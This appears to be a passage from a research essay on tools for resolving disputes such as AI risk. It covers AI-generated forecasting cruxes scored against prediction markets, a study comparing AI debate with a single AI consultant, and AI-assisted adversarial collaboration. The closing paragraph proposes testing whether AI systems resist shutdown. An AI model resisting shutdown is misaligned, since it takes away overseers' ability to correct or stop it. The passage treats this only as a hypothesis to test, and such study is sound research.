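The eight models scored between 0.009 and 0.016 bits. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and only the three strongest models clearly beat the 0.007 bits expected from picking a moment at random. Picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to a move to about 57% for the best model, 55% for random timing and 71% with hindsight. No model could reach the hindsight figure, because some of the largest movements come from events nobody could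 have foreseen. Scores closely tracked general ability, so the stronger models released since then would probably do better.

The wording of a crux made a surprising difference to its score. One question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of December. Claude's crux was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The police arrested two suspects on October 25, the market moved, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. FRI's question about METR had a similar problem.

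Dai and colleagues also gave the cruxes, with their answers, to other models forecasting the same events. Claude's cruxes reduced the forecasters' average error score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less, apparently because many were about announcements, which can move a market without revealing much about the outcome.

This method can't score cruxes for extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the price would mean little. It could work for nearer questions about AI, such as whether a government will require safety tests. For extinction, researchers could ask a panel like FRI's for forecasts before and after each crux resolves. That score would show how far a crux moves the average forecaster, but researchers would also need FRI's value of discrimination to find out whether the crux brings the two camps closer.

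### Two AIs arguing, or one giving advice

Once the arguments in a dispute have been found, readers still need to judge them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for AI to help in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and gave them factual claims that experts had checked, for example about how well cloth masks work. Each person first judged a claim true or false. In some sessions, participants then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds and could question either. In others, they talked to a single copy, the consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

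People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a consultant. People with mainstream views benefited most from debate, ending 15 points ahead of those who had a consultant. For skeptics the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance. When a consultant argued against the right answer, only 49% of the people who had started with that answer kept it. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4% to 10% for debate.

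The comparison makes consultants look worse than they would in practice, since few people would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. In the study, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one. A single adviser would therefore beat a debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time, as a good chatbot probably is about COVID-19. Nobody can say how often a chatbot is right about AI risk, so hearing two sides seems safer.

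Researchers can't measure in the same way whether debate would improve people's judgments about AI risk, because there is no checked answer to compare those judgments with. They could measure its effect on narrower claims, such as claims about what the 2023 survey of AI researchers found. A debate also has only two sides, and each debater tries to persuade the judge. Debate would therefore probably produce good counterarguments, but the debaters would have no particular reason to look for a crux.

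### When the disputants take part

According to the podcast study, its method is for observers and policymakers and may not help the speakers themselves to agree. That seems realistic, given how little FRI's participants changed their views. It is also unclear how much observers gain, because nobody seems to have tested whether reading such a map helps people understand the dispute better than listening to the interviews.

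Disputants did change their views in a collaboration that Mellers and colleagues published in June 2026. Philip Tetlock, who also took part in FRI's project, was a coauthor. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. One question was whether people overestimate more when the group is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted and organized each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The psychologists revised the drafts and ran two experiments, in which people did overestimate more in that case. After the two groups saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

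The researchers didn't compare this with a collaboration without AI, so it doesn't show how much the models contributed. They suggest that AI makes collaborations easier to start and can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. It could also save time. Several of the 29 scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found such projects harder than ordinary ones, and one described long discussions of method in which agreeing was very difficult. But the psychologists probably changed their minds mostly because of the data. The surveyed scholars, whose projects were all complete or nearly so, rarely gave up their original theory even after running experiments, though many came to understand the problem better.

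The two camps could run an experiment on a premise of the extinction argument, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown, though not on extinction itself. Skeptics can dismiss a demonstration of such resistance if they had no say in its design. A language model could draft twenty versions of a shutdown test, and each camp could cross out those whose result it would ignore. Any that remained would be worth running.
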